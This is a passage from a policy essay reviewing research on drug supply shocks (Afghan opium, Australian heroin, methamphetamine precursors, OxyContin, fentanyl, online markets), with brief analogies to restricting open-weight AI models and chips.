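The evidence for displacement is better in Pakistan. Satellite images suggest that farmers grew about 9,100 hectares of poppy there in 2025, nearly as much as UNODC found in all of Afghanistan. Some of the growers are Afghans. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica, 2026) draws on interviews with two men who left to grow poppy, one in Pakistan and one in Iran. The ban stopped them from growing it at home, but they still had the skills and needed the money.

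New supply from the region may also explain why the price of Afghan opium fell in 2025 even though Afghan output fell too. The average price rose from below $100 a kilogram before the ban to $780 in 2024, then dropped to $570 the next year. UNODC suggests that growers elsewhere were adding to supply, traders were selling stocks faster, or the market was settling after the first shock, but it can't yet tell how much each contributed.

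It would be more dangerous if users moved from heroin to synthetic opioids, which laboratories can make without poppies. In 2024, authorities in ten European countries found more than 50,000 tablets containing nitazenes, up from 23,000 in 2023 and 380 in 2022. Nitazenes are synthetic opioids, and some are stronger than fentanyl. The increase coincides with the ban but doesn't show that the ban caused heroin users to switch. EUDA still considers synthetic opioids a relatively small part of Europe's drug market, although they are a serious problem in the Baltic countries. If the shortage Carpentier described arrives in 2027, it will be a much better test of whether heroin users switch.

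### Who paid for the ban

The price of opium rose about tenfold, but most farmers had almost none to sell, and their total income from it fell by 92 percent between 2022 and 2023. Before the ban, opium had provided up to half the income of households that grew it. In 2025, a hectare of poppy in Helmand earned about $17,000, compared with $1,600 for cotton and $800 for wheat, the main replacement.

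Some land was worth farming only for opium, and four districts in Helmand and Farah provinces lost up to a quarter of their farmland in three years as growers gave up fields where wheat did not cover the costs. Day laborers who had worked on the harvest also lost income, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). Drought, cuts in foreign aid and the return of about four million Afghans from neighboring countries also contributed to the hardship. But farmers in the provinces where poppy has increased most told Bjelica about debts and poor returns from legal crops, and those who had long depended on poppy said the ban had left them with no workable alternative.

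By raising the price of opium, the ban made some of the people who organize the heroin trade richer, at least until their stocks run out. A ton of opium worth $75,000 in 2022 would have sold for about $780,000 in 2024. Large traders and exporters probably held 60 percent of the stocks, while only 30 percent of farmers had any, mostly in small amounts.

### The Australian shortage

Australia's heroin came mainly from Myanmar and its neighbors. Heroin use and overdose deaths grew through the late 1990s. In January 2001, users across the country reported that they could hardly find the drug. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that the shortage was worst in New South Wales, the largest market. The price of a gram there rose from about A$220 to A$320, and purity dropped sharply. If purity halved, for example, the price of a pure gram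 would have almost tripled.

Opioid overdose deaths in Australia among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001, and stayed below 400 in the next two years. Deaths had already fallen from 1,116 in 1999, so the shortage may not explain the whole drop, but the fall in 2001 was much steeper. Degenhardt, Day and colleagues found in *Effects of a sustained heroin shortage in three Australian States* that fatal and non-fatal heroin overdoses fell by 40 to 85 percent, depending on the state and the measure.

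Some users moved to other drugs, mainly cocaine in New South Wales and methamphetamine elsewhere. The same study found some evidence of this shift, but no increase in recorded overdoses from those drugs. Clinics and pharmacies in New South Wales and Victoria gave out fewer needles, so at least some people seem to have injected less instead of switching to another drug. Property crime in New South Wales rose briefly, as one would expect if dependent users needed more cash, and then fell.

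The worst of the shortage lasted only a few months, but the market took years to recover. By 2003 price and use had stabilized, and users again described heroin as easy or very easy to get, according to the Beckley Foundation, a British drug-policy organization. But price, purity and availability had not returned to their 2000 levels.

### What caused it

Australian officials and researchers argued about three explanations, which Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating explanations of the Australian ‘heroin shortage’*, compare.

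One possible explanation for the Australian heroin shortage is that police seizures cut the supply. The Australian government had spent more on drug policing since the late 1990s, and police had broken up several large smuggling groups. In October 2000, a few weeks before the shortage began, Australian and Fijian police seized more than 300 kilograms of heroin in Fiji. A small number of groups brought in much of the country's heroin, so losing a few of them could have removed a large share of smuggling capacity at once. This explanation fits the shortage's sudden start better than the others do, but police had made seizures just as large in earlier years without causing a shortage.

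In 2001 the head of the Australian Federal Police, Mick Keelty, suggested that Asian crime groups had decided to sell methamphetamine instead of heroin. Producers in Myanmar were making large amounts of methamphetamine, and falling prices in Australia had made heroin less profitable. But a group can sell both drugs, and the higher heroin price after January 2001 should have drawn some sellers back to it.

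Poor harvests in Myanmar are one possible explanation for the Australian shortage. Myanmar's opium output fell by almost half between 1997 and 1999. Heroin use and overdose deaths also declined around 2001 in British Columbia, a Canadian province that bought heroin from the same region, and that decline is hard to attribute to Australian police. But Myanmar's output had partly recovered in 2000, and Australia used only a small part of it. A gradual decline in opium production also doesn't explain why heroin vanished from Australia within weeks. The first Taliban ban can't explain the shortage either, because the shortage began before the first Afghan harvest that the ban reduced.

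The main official study, *The causes, course and consequences of the heroin shortage in Australia* (2004), concluded that a combination of factors was probably responsible. Its researchers interviewed 82 dependent heroin users and 172 people working in health and law enforcement. One plausible sequence is that smaller harvests and lower profits made Australia less attractive to traffickers, and that police then removed importers whom nobody was eager to replace. If so, the same policing might not cause a shortage in another country.

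Australian users faced a shortage almost immediately, presumably because dealers in the country held little heroin in reserve, whereas Afghan stocks protected European users for more than a year. If a state such as China stopped its AI developers from releasing open-weight models, it could probably end new supply from its own territory quickly. Users would notice little at first, however, because they could keep running and copying the models they had already downloaded, which, unlike heroin, are not used up.

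## Methamphetamine: cutting off the chemicals

Synthetic drugs such as methamphetamine and fentanyl need precursor chemicals rather than a crop, and these chemicals often come from a legal industry that a government can inspect. Methamphetamine is a strong, long-lasting stimulant. In the mid-1990s American producers made most of it from ephedrine, an asthma medicine, or pseudoephedrine, a decongestant found in cold tablets. In 1995 the US government cut off much of the supply of both, and methamphetamine became scarce within months.

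### The 1995 shortage

Import records led the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to Clifton Pharmaceuticals, a Pennsylvania tablet maker. According to DEA's *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990's* (1996), several importers were bringing in huge amounts of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and Clifton was the main customer of them all. Clifton sold mostly to three mail-order firms, whose products police kept finding in illegal laboratories in California. In May 1995, after buying 20 million tablets from Clifton undercover, agents raided its plant and seized 25 tons of the two chemicals. In August, new federal rules required distributors of ephedrine tablets to register and keep records. American officials had also persuaded the Swiss, Czech and Indian governments to help stop shipments to traffickers in Mexico.

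In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared California data from the months before and after the action. The price of methamphetamine tripled, and purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent and admissions to drug treatment by 35 percent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent, and felony arrests for the drug fell by half.

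The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions took up to 18 months to approach their earlier levels. Anyone watching only the price would have thought the shortage was over long before its effects on health had faded. Lower purity may explain part of the delay in admissions, and some users who had stopped or cut down presumably took time to start again.

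Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, which is surprising given how often police blame methamphetamine for both. Perhaps the drug causes less crime than police believe. Some users may also have stolen more to pay the higher price, offsetting a drop in crime among those who used less.

National data broadly support the California results. Cunningham and Finlay (2012), in *Parental Substance Use and Foster Care*, used DEA records to estimate the monthly price of a pure gram of methamphetamine. They found a sharp rise that lasted from September 1995 to February 1996. Heroin and cocaine prices showed no similar movement, so a general change in drug policing is an unlikely cause. They suggest that California's producers recovered sooner because the trade was more sophisticated there. Neither study can cleanly separate the effect of the May raid from that of the August rules.

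However, Reuter and Caulkins (2003) pointed out in an editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, that the official price series shows no increase in 1995. The series may have missed a brief shortage that was worst in a few western states, and other measures changed as they would in a shortage. For example, the share of male arrestees in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. The shortage was almost certainly real, but the size of the price rise is less certain.

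### Why it worked when arrests had not

Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are hard to make without a large industrial plant. As of 2004, nine factories made most of the world's supply, according to Cunningham and Finlay, and the United States produced no ephedrine. The trade was also concentrated further down the chain. DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States* describes one manufacturer that in 17 months bought about 191 tons of the two chemicals, most of which ended up with methamphetamine traffickers. By contrast, arresting any one retail cocaine seller hardly affects supply.

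These suppliers were also legal companies, with fixed addresses, import declarations and a business to lose. Prosecuting them had been slow because the government had to prove that a seller knew or had good reason to believe that the tablets would be used to make illegal drugs, and sellers routinely denied it. Under the 1995 rules, the DEA could put a dangerous distributor out of business by refusing to register it, without proving criminal intent.

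Producers could replace ephedrine with pseudoephedrine, which works just as well. But the raid on Clifton removed large amounts of both, and producers needed time to find other sellers. Cunningham and Finlay report that pseudoephedrine was the source material in 2 percent of the laboratories police seized in 1994. By 1996 it was the main precursor in almost half.

Scarcity probably raised the price of methamphetamine much more than the cost of the chemicals did. The DEA reported that traffickers paid $45,000 for a 25-kilogram barrel of ephedrine in mid-1995 and $60,000 to $80,000 in January 1996. That increase added only about $1 to $2 to the cost of a gram of methamphetamine, based on the DEA's estimates of how much the chemicals could produce. In California the drug cost as much as $26 a gram even when bought by the pound, so costs would have had to rise far more to triple the price. Producers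 who couldn't get enough ephedrine made less methamphetamine, and buyers bid up the price of what was left or accepted a weaker drug.

### Limits on cold medicines

Congress kept leaving out a form of the chemicals that producers could use. The 1988 law exempted tablets after pressure from the companies that sold them, and police found ephedrine tablets in an illegal laboratory within a month of its passage. The table combines the histories given by the DEA, Cunningham and Finlay, and Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*

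| Controls in force | What they restricted | What producers turned to |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine powder | Ephedrine tablets, and powder smuggled from abroad |
| August 1995 | Tablets with ephedrine as the only active ingredient | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| Late 1997 | Most wholesale trade in pseudoephedrine | Cold medicines in blister packs |
| 2004 to 2006 | Retail sales of cold medicines | Small purchases at many shops, and methamphetamine from Mexico |

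The last set of controls affected ordinary shoppers. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine a customer could buy. They also made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and most required customers to show identification. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

Because states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare them with one another, much as Kuziemko and Levitt did for cocaine. This design is stronger than comparing California before and after 1995. Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced the number of laboratories police discovered by 36 percent. The number of laboratories operating may have fallen by more, because police used the shops' records of buyers to find producers. For example, if half of all laboratories closed but police became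 10 percent more likely to find each remaining one, discoveries would fall by only 45 percent.

Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so production capacity within a state fell less than the number of laboratories did, by about 26 percent. Any effect on the drug market was too small to detect. Estimates of the change in price range from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 a gram, against an earlier average of $49, and none is statistically significant. Purity may even have risen slightly. The laws had no detectable effect on positive drug tests among workers or hospital patients, or on drug arrests.

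Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a doctor's prescription for pseudoephedrine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014), in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, had only one state to study, so they compared it with a weighted mix of places whose earlier figures were similar, mainly Kentucky, Tennessee and Washington, DC. Over two years police seized 1,209 small laboratories in Mississippi, compared with 3,500 in the weighted mix. The law seems to have removed about 2,291 laboratories, or 65 percent, but the price of methamphetamine did not change detectably. They had no usable data on how many people took the drug.

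Closing home laboratories still helped, because they catch fire, poison the people living in them and leave toxic waste. But Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker put the national cost of cleanup at $29 million in 2005 and of injuries and deaths from laboratory accidents at $32 million. Methamphetamine cost the country about $23 billion that year, so closing every small laboratory would have removed less than 1 percent of that cost.

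### Supply from Mexico

Home laboratories were too small a part of the trade for these laws to cause a shortage. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg cite official estimates, based on seizures, that laboratories able to make less than 10 pounds at a time supplied about 35 percent of the methamphetamine Americans used in 2004, while 53 percent came across the southwestern border, probably from Mexico. Domestic production was roughly 47 percent of supply, so if the laws cut it by 26 percent, they removed about 12 percent of the national total, which large producers could replace using methods they already had.

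Mexican traffickers were already well placed to supply the American market. They had taken over much of the western US trade from motorcycle gangs after the 1988 law, and ran large laboratories on both sides of the border. They could also use their existing routes and dealers for cocaine, heroin and marijuana. Law-enforcement officials told the Associated Press (2007) that 80 percent or more of the American supply came from Mexico by July 2007. Although the laws didn't create this trade, they helped it by removing some of its competitors.

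Mexico restricted imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009. Small laboratories in the United States then became more common again, and groups of buyers got around the limits on cold medicine sales by each buying a small amount, a practice known as "smurfing". The shortage did not last, so Mexican producers must have found other chemicals or other sources.

Methamphetamine is now pure and cheap. Caulkins (2025), in *Comment to the United States Sentencing Commission*, cites average purity of 91.3 percent among street dealers and 95.2 percent among high-level suppliers, so sellers rarely dilute the drug. A gram costs about $46, compared with an average of about $49 before the cold-medicine laws. The two prices come from different data, but after two decades of inflation, the drug is much cheaper in real terms.

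### How often precursor controls work

James Cunningham and Liu (2003) studied four federal precursor rules and found that three of them, from 1989, 1995 and 1997, led to large falls in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in western states. Reuter and Caulkins checked those results against other evidence. These are some of the changes they compared:

| Measure | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
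| Methamphetamine hospital admissions, western states | −35% (California only) | −48% to −71% | −38% to −61% |
| Emergency visits involving methamphetamine, US | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Emergency visits involving other drugs, US | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Deaths involving methamphetamine, six cities | +9% | −4% | −23% |

The 1989 result is the least convincing. Emergency visits for cocaine, heroin and marijuana also fell sharply then, during the campaign against Colombian traffickers, so something other than precursor control probably contributed. The evidence for 1995 is much stronger. For 1997, arrestee tests and treatment admissions showed little sign of a fall, but Cunningham and Finlay later found a price rise, smaller than the one in 1995, that lasted about a year. A national survey showed no drop in the number of new users after any of the three rules.

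The success of a precursor control depends a good deal on the size of the producers it affects. *Impact of US and Canadian precursor regulation on methamphetamine purity* (2009) found that purity fell by 16 to 67 percentage points after the US regulated the forms of precursor that large producers used. Rules in 1996 and 2001 on the forms that small producers used had little or no effect. After Canada introduced precursor controls in 2003, American purity rose by 13 to 15 percentage points, possibly because the controls hurt producers of low-quality methamphetamine and left the better product on the market.

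Precursor control has worked for other drugs too. Giommoni, in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, reviewed twelve studies by James Cunningham's team and found that purity and demand for treatment fell after controls on the chemicals used to make heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine. Much of the favorable evidence therefore comes from one group of researchers. A broader review, *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (2025), also concludes that these controls can work. It attributes the failures to rules on chemicals that producers weren't using, rules aimed at small operations, and suppliers who found new sources or routes.

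Even the successful controls worked only briefly. In James Cunningham and Liu's study, the effects had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. Reuter and Caulkins argue that researchers should therefore measure the total benefit over time, not just the initial drop. For example, if hospital admissions fall by 50 percent and then recover in a straight line over 18 months, the average reduction is 25 percent, so the control prevents as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. That is a real gain, but companies may have to keep records, and patients may have fewer medicines to choose from, for years after producers have adapted.

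Controls can also change who runs the trade. Small producers had dominated the methamphetamine market in the Czech Republic. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found more organized crime and foreign involvement there after precursor controls, and no clear reduction in methamphetamine poisonings. Small producers may be less able than large groups to find a new source of precursors abroad.

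If AI developers respond as methamphetamine producers did, restricting an input that only a few firms make, such as advanced chips, could cause a sharp shortage that would last only until developers found a substitute or a supplier outside the controls.

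## Opioids: the move to fentanyl and the shortage of 2023

Opioids are painkilling drugs that include morphine, heroin and fentanyl. A person dependent on one can stave off withdrawal with another, so when one opioid is scarce, users tend to look for another. In the United States, many people who misused prescription painkillers moved to heroin after 2010, and fentanyl then replaced most of the heroin. In 2023 fentanyl seems to have become scarce, and overdose deaths began their first lasting fall in half a century.

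### The reformulation of OxyContin

In 1996, Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a pill that released the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours. Anyone who crushed the pill could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In April 2010 Purdue introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one. No other company made the pill, so nobody else could supply the crushable version, and any adaptation had to come from users.

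Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, measured that adaptation by comparing states. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island, so the new pill should have had a larger effect in Rhode Island. Until then, heroin deaths had been no higher in high-misuse states and had grown no faster there, but from 2011 they grew much faster. For each extra percentage point of earlier misuse, OxyContin misuse fell by 0.8 percentage points and annual heroin deaths rose by 2.5 per 100,000 residents. This works out to about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 a year for each percentage point drop in misuse.

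The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21 percent if OxyContin had not been reformulated, so the reformulation may account for as much as 80 percent of the increase. That is an upper estimate, because they had to extrapolate to a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin. Heroin deaths had also begun to rise slowly in 2007, before the reformulation. But they found little support for rival explanations. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict the rise in heroin deaths, and the result held when they excluded Florida, which was closing clinics that sold opioids freely at about the same time.

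The new pill worked as Purdue intended, and OxyContin misuse fell by about 40 percent nationally. Total overdose deaths did not fall detectably in the next three years, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction. Because heroin is more lethal than OxyContin, deaths could stay level even if only some users switched to it. In one survey of 153 OxyContin users, a third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of them had moved to heroin.

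Alpert and colleagues raised the possibility that a pill that is harder to abuse could still save lives later by keeping people from starting, but the first long-run results were discouraging. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that over a longer period the reformulation led illegal drug markets to grow and change.

### Why fentanyl replaced heroin

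Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain and in surgery. It began to spread through North American drug markets around 2014, moving west from the eastern United States. By 2020, synthetic opioids, mostly illegal fentanyl, were involved in 60 percent of American overdose deaths, according to *Rapid Changes in Illegally Manufactured Fentanyl Products and Prices* (Kilmer, Pardo and colleagues, 2022).

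Most of fentanyl's advantages go to suppliers. It is dozens of times as strong as heroin by weight. Caulkins told the Washington Examiner, in *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, that a dose of pure fentanyl would be so small that users could hardly measure it, which is why dealers dilute it. A cautious assumption is that a kilogram of fentanyl replaces 25 kilograms of heroin. A smuggler who charges $2,000 a kilogram, as in Reuter's example of the cocaine pilot, would then add $50,000 to the cost of the heroin but only $2,000 to that of the fentanyl. Smugglers probably charge more per kilogram for a more valuable load, which would narrow the gap. Even so, a small package is easier to hide, and everyone who handles it can spread the risk of prison over many more doses.

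Fentanyl also needs no crop. Afghan farmers harvested about 27 kilograms of opium per hectare in 2022, and a kilogram of heroin takes roughly ten kilograms of opium. Making 25 kilograms of heroin therefore requires about nine hectares of poppy and a growing season. Fentanyl producers need chemicals and a laboratory, and they can set up the laboratory almost anywhere. Dasgupta (2026) writes in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* that a Chinese ban on fentanyl production in 2018 created an opening for producers in Mexico, much closer to American buyers.

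Users had less choice about the move to fentanyl. Dealers mixed it into heroin or pressed it into fake painkillers, and eventually many buyers could find little else.

Critics of drug policy often argue that bans push a market toward more compact and potent products, a claim known as the iron law of prohibition. If traffickers' costs come mainly from concealment and risk, they save money by fitting more doses into each package. The switch to fentanyl fits the claim well, as does the move from marijuana to cocaine that Kleiman suggested.

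Heroin had been illegal in the United States for about ninety years before fentanyl replaced it. European countries ban heroin too, yet synthetic opioids are still a fairly small part of their drug market. Prohibition had given suppliers a reason to sell something stronger all along, so the change probably came when they learned to make fentanyl cheaply and found a way to get it to American dealers. The claim that prohibition favors stronger drugs also fits what traffickers ship better than what users buy. Street methamphetamine became weaker after the 1995 action against its precursors, and street fentanyl seems to have become weaker after 2023.

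### Signs of a shortage

Deaths from synthetic opioids in the United States rose more than 25-fold in 15 years, to a peak of 76,000 in 2023. They began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (*Science*, 2026), Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues argue that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade sharply reduced deaths. Their co-authors include Caulkins, Pollack and Reuter, whose earlier work is much more pessimistic about enforcement.

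In the DEA's tests of seized fentanyl powder, average purity peaked at about 25 percent in 2023 and fell to about 11 percent by the end of 2024, according to *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova 2026). Pill purity also fell. Some samples come from wholesale shipments, which tend to be purer than what users buy, so a change in their share of the samples could change the average.

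Street prices don't seem to have risen, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic*. But if a gram of powder cost the same while its purity fell from 25 to 11 percent, the price per gram of pure fentanyl more than doubled. Some researchers think the flat street price shows that demand has shrunk along with supply. Reuter disagreed in an interview with EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, arguing that prices should have fallen if demand had dropped. The dilution supports Reuter's view, because dealers who had enough fentanyl but too few customers would have little reason to sell a weaker product at the same price.

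Police also found less fentanyl. The number of seizures that laboratories reported fell by 37 percent between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Less policing could produce the same fall, but this one came before Trump returned to office in January 2025. The transfer of thousands of agents to immigration work under his administration, which a senior American drug enforcement official described to Inter-American Dialogue, therefore can't explain it.

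The timing of users' complaints roughly fits a shortage in 2023. In a Reddit group about fentanyl, the word "drought" appeared in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1 percent) between January 2020 and June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (3.6 percent) between July 2023 and October 2024, according to Vangelov and Reuter in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?* Moderators banned posts about shortages for a while, and complaints surged again when they lifted the ban. Reddit users aren't typical fentanyl users, and a word can catch on once a few people use it. Still, they were describing a shortage before researchers had proposed one to explain the fall in deaths.

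Canada provides the best clue to where the disruption began. Mexican groups make most of the fentanyl used in the United States, but Canadian groups make most of the fentanyl used in Canada, so a crackdown on the Mexican border or a fight between Mexican cartels should have had little effect on Canadian users. Yet opioid deaths, hospital admissions and ambulance calls for opioid poisoning also began to fall in Canada in the third quarter of 2023. Mexican and Canadian producers both depend on precursors from China, so the disruption may have begun there.

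### The Chinese connection

The Chinese government removed online advertisements for precursors, closed some of the marketplaces that carried them and warned chemical companies against selling to drug producers. Petrova connects these measures to a November 2023 summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, where the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely on drugs. The DEA reported in 2025 that Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling to foreign buyers.

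The summit came too late to have started the shortage, since Reddit complaints rose in July and deaths were already falling, but the agreement could have prolonged or deepened it. Chinese officials may also have acted earlier, because both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration had pressed them to. Vangelov and colleagues say only that the disruption was possibly tied to Chinese government actions, and the evidence does not support a much stronger claim.

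*Triangulating Friction Points in the Fentanyl Supply Chain* (Austin, Timbs and Potter, 2026) instead uses shipping records, seizures and deaths to attribute the fall in deaths in substantial part to operations against Mexican cartels. That would help explain the American figures but not the Canadian ones. The civil war inside the Sinaloa cartel, another popular explanation, broke out in September 2024, more than a year after deaths began to fall.

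### Other explanations for the fall in deaths

The most detailed criticism, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026), compares the DEA's national purity figures with fentanyl deaths in each region of the United States. If purity determined deaths, deaths should have risen as purity rose.

| Region | Change in monthly death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity up 102%) | Change in monthly death rate, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity down 55%) |
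|---|---|---|
| Northeast | −20.3% | −48.8% |
| Midwest | −45.4% | −47.5% |
| South | −15.1% | −46.5% |
| West | +9.0% | −44.2% |

Overdose deaths rose with fentanyl purity only in the West. They later fell with purity everywhere, but many other things were also improving after the pandemic. Vangelov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between purity and overdose deaths, while Dasgupta and colleagues found a higher correlation, 0.63, between consumer price inflation and overdose deaths. Inflation is an implausible cause of these deaths, but two figures that rise and then fall over the same few years tend to be correlated even if neither affects the other.

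To deal with this, Dasgupta and colleagues removed the trend from each series and checked whether unexpected monthly changes in purity went with changes in deaths. They found this link in the Northeast and Midwest during the year when purity fell. Each percentage point of lower purity went with 0.027 fewer monthly deaths per 100,000 people in the Northeast and 0.021 fewer in the Midwest. Purity fell by 13.5 points, which at those rates would account for a little over a third of the drop in deaths in each region. They suspect that even this link is spurious, and 12 months of data is too little to measure it well. But their results are consistent with a large effect of purity alongside other causes.

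They also point out that DEA laboratories concentrated on seizures of 800 grams or more in 2023 and 2024, and that large seizures tend to be purer. This may have inflated the peak in purity and so exaggerated the later fall. It also weakens their own test, because the fact that deaths did not rise with purity matters less if the earlier rise in purity was partly an effect of the sampling.

Urine tests avoid the problem because they measure what people took. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (Giangrande and Swartz, 2026) reports on 339 people entering treatment at a Chicago clinic. Among those who tested positive for fentanyl, concentrations were 54 percent lower in 2024 and 72 percent lower in 2025 than in 2023. Morphine, which the body produces from heroin, did not decline, so these patients hadn't just cut down on all opioids.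 The study covers only one clinic, where patients were 57 years old on average, but the result supports the DEA's figures and extends them by a year.

Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*, found a much smaller role for supply. Fentanyl's share of illegal drug seizures fell from 28.8 to 23.2 percent while opioid deaths halved. Using differences between states, they associated the decline in fentanyl's share with about 340 fewer deaths a month, or 9 percent of the total drop in deaths. But their measure counts seizures of weak and strong fentanyl the same, so it would miss most of a shortage that dealers handled by diluting the drug.

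Timing in individual states is a more serious problem. According to Dasgupta, 45 states reached their highest overdose death rate before the middle of 2023, 25 of them in 2020 or 2021. Deaths in Toronto also peaked around the start of 2021, while fentanyl purity there stayed high until early 2024. A shortage that began in 2023 can't have caused those earlier peaks. It may explain why the decline then became so steep, since deaths slowed most sharply in 2024 in all four American regions.

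### Fewer users and safer habits

Part of the earlier decline probably came from a shrinking number of users. Doctors wrote fewer opioid prescriptions, so fewer people became dependent on painkillers and later moved to illegal drugs. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. It also cites a model that predicted in 2022, before anyone could have known about a shortage, that opioid deaths would peak in 2023.

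Fentanyl also killed many of the people most likely to die from it. Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* calls this "depletion of the susceptibles". If deaths outpace the arrival of new users, the population at risk shrinks and deaths fall. Burke and Jalal, whose commentary the Cato Institute summarizes, suggest that the pandemic sped this up. They see some of the recent decline as a return to the long-term trend after an unusual surge, and think deaths could start rising again.

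People who still use fentanyl may also be using it more safely. Many have switched from injecting to smoking, or take smaller amounts. Dealers have added xylazine, an animal tranquilizer that makes users sleep, so they inject less often. Health services have handed out far more naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, and expanded treatment with methadone and buprenorphine, opioids that doctors prescribe to prevent withdrawal. Brookings notes that naloxone access and buprenorphine prescribing grew quickly around the time deaths began to fall.

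All of these could reduce deaths, but they don't explain why fentanyl became weaker or why users complained that they couldn't find it. Naloxone saves people after they have taken the drug, so it doesn't affect the purity of what police seize. Falling demand could reduce the number of seizures, but it doesn't explain well why the drug became more diluted.

A shortage therefore seems likely, and it probably saved many lives, but nobody has established how many. The smaller population of users and the safer habits probably also reduced deaths, especially where deaths had been falling since 2021.

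### Why the shortage has lasted

Deaths have continued to fall, but the decline is slowing and uneven. Dasgupta reports an estimated 66,937 overdose deaths from all drugs in the year to April 2026, down 40.5 percent from a peak of 112,418 in the year to August 2023. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, found a 12 percent drop in the year to March 2026, but deaths rose in 430 of the 1,624 counties with a clear trend, including several in Arizona and New Mexico. Arizona's increases may be partly due to its moving from fake pills to fentanyl powder later than most states.

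This is much better than the record on cocaine would suggest. It is also better than the record on methamphetamine, where the effects of precursor controls faded within about two years. Caulkins told Inter-American Dialogue that it is a puzzle why traffickers haven't found another source of fentanyl precursors. Enforcement by the United States, Mexico and Canada may have helped prolong the disruption, though Caulkins notes that the disruption began before the current American and Mexican presidents took office.

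The case therefore weakens the general claim that interdiction can't work against a large, established market, but it doesn't show that every kind of interdiction can work. If China caused the shortage, it did so by putting pressure on legal chemical companies that it had the power to close. Few countries have the regulatory capacity to enforce precursor controls on a large scale, according to a University of Maryland news article (Driscoll, 2026).

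Vangelov and colleagues still expect pressure for supply to return, because people who want fentanyl will keep paying for it. Traffickers could buy precursors from India, develop a different way to make fentanyl, or sell other synthetic opioids such as nitazenes, which need different chemicals. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* recounts that China had earlier, in 2017, placed controls on carfentanil, an even stronger relative of fentanyl. American overdose deaths dipped in 2018 but were climbing again by 2019.

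Vangelov and colleagues recommend using the shortage to expand treatment and prevention, so that fewer people want fentanyl if it becomes plentiful again. Young Americans already seem less inclined to start using it than older ones were. If that continues, the shortage's benefit could last even after traffickers find new chemicals, because fewer people will want to buy.

For AI, this history suggests that making one model less dangerous, for instance by removing hazardous knowledge before release, will achieve little while users can get an equally capable substitute. It also suggests that restricting an input every developer needs could limit supply for several years, though developers would have a strong reason to find a way around the restriction.

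## Closing online drug markets and file-sharing sites

Police have closed many sites that sold drugs or offered pirated films. Replacing a closed site takes a server, some software and users who are willing to move, whereas a fentanyl producer who loses a supplier has to find more chemicals. Much of the activity on these sites is visible to any visitor, so researchers can follow sellers and users from week to week. Drug sellers still need a physical product, but a pirated film is a file, like a set of model weights.

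### Silk Road and Operation Onymous

Online drug markets, or cryptomarkets, look much like eBay. Sellers post listings, buyers leave feedback, and the drugs come by mail. Users connect through Tor, a network that hides their location and that of the market's servers, and pay in bitcoin. The first of these markets, Silk Road, opened in 2011 and made about $200 million in sales, by the FBI's estimate, before American authorities closed it and arrested its founder in October 2013. Over the next six weeks, the number of dealers doubled on one rival market and more than quadrupled on another, according to counts cited in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017).

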